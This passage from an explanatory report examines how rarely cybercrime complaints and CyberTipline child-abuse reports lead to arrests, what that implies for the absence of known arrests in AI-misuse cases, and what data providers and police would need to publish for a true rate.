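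The arrests and complaints in this fraction don't match very well, because the complaints include all sorts of internet fraud, while most of the arrests counted were for hacking. A man arrested for selling nonexistent puppies online could easily be missing from the arrests, although his victims are among the complaints. Eoyang and colleagues thought that up to 193,700 of the complaints could credibly be called serious attempts at a breach. Dividing the arrests by that number instead gives about 0.5 per cent. Also, not every local police force reported its arrests, and a single arrest may solve hundreds of complaints.

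The FBI reported only nine convictions in 2016 from cases it developed from the centre's complaints, down from 19 in 2015.

No newer estimate of this kind appears to be public. Third Way's later paper, *The Need for Better Metrics on Cybercrime*, repeated that arrests follow less than 1 per cent of incidents but described the data as incomplete. Complaints have since more than tripled, to over a million in 2025, so the arrest rate is now lower unless arrests have risen as much.

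It is therefore unsurprising that no arrests are known in the 24 company-reported cases. If each case had a 0.3 per cent chance of leading to an arrest, the chance of seeing none would be about 93 per cent. Even if one in ten of these attackers were caught, the chance of seeing none would still be 8 per cent. These cases aren't a random sample, and police presumably try harder after an attack on 17 organisations than after a stolen password. Still, the lack of known arrests can't show that people who hack or deceive with AI escape more often than those who do so without it.

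Reports of child abuse material lead to arrests far more often. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that between 5 and 7.6 per cent of CyberTipline reports in the United States lead to arrests. The lower figure comes from testimony to Congress in 2023, and the higher one from an interview with a police officer. Both cover only reports that went to the regional Internet Crimes Against Children task forces.

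The task forces received 908,762 reports in 2023, so the estimates imply that roughly 45,000 to 69,000 reports led to an arrest. The number of people arrested must be lower, because hundreds of reports may concern the same offender. The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in all that year, mostly about users abroad. The reports that led to an arrest make up between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent of that total, about as low as Third Way's rate for hacking. Including arrests by foreign police would raise that share, but nobody seems to have added them up.

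Grossman and colleagues interviewed 66 people, including police officers, prosecutors and staff at technology companies. Many thought that more investigation would uncover more abusers. But it is hard for officers to know which reports to pursue, because two reports about a single uploaded image can seem identical even though one leads nowhere and the other leads to a man who is abusing a child. Besides leading to arrests, reports can help police reach victims. One task force officer estimated that 3.8 per cent of his state's reports in 2022 led police to rescue a child or contact one who was being blackmailed.

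These rates may not hold for AI-made images. NCMEC counted 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024, according to The Star's *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025). But most of the AI-related reports for 2025 as a whole came from Amazon and identified nobody, so comparing the 36 prosecutions NBC News found with such a total would be a very poor measure of how often police catch the people who make these images.

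No updated arrest rate for CyberTipline reports appears to be public. Pfefferkorn called for one in *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, asking police to work with outside researchers to show how many reports they investigate and how many lead to prosecutions.

### The data that would give a true rate

A true rate has to start with a group of offenders and follow all of them, including those whom nobody catches. For users whom providers ban, that would require:

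- the number of people, rather than accounts, banned for each kind of serious harm
- how many of them the provider reported to the authorities, and in which countries
- what the police did with each report, including the ones they closed
- the result in court, including dropped charges, acquittals and cases against minors
- several years of follow-up, since Hayashi's case took 19 months from crime to verdict and many take longer.

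Providers and police could do this without publishing names. If each referral had a case number, the police could send back the outcome under that number, and an independent body could publish the totals. The first item would be the hardest, because a provider often can't tell whether ten accounts belong to ten people or one. Even complete figures would leave out people who run open-weight models at home and those the provider never detects.

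Incident databases could help sooner and at lower cost by adding fields for a case's latest legal status and the date an editor last checked it. Researchers would then no longer have to search thousands of news stories to learn whether a suspect was convicted, though the selection problem would remain.

OpenAI says its Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will include anonymised examples and "relevant data to support these findings", but Rijo points out that the company hasn't listed the measures it will publish. So far, it hasn't committed to giving the number of bans, breaking referrals down by country or reporting their outcomes.

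The most useful addition would be a table of how many referrals the police answered, how many led to an arrest or a charge, and how many were false alarms. OpenAI could publish the first number from its own files, even if the police never told it the other two.
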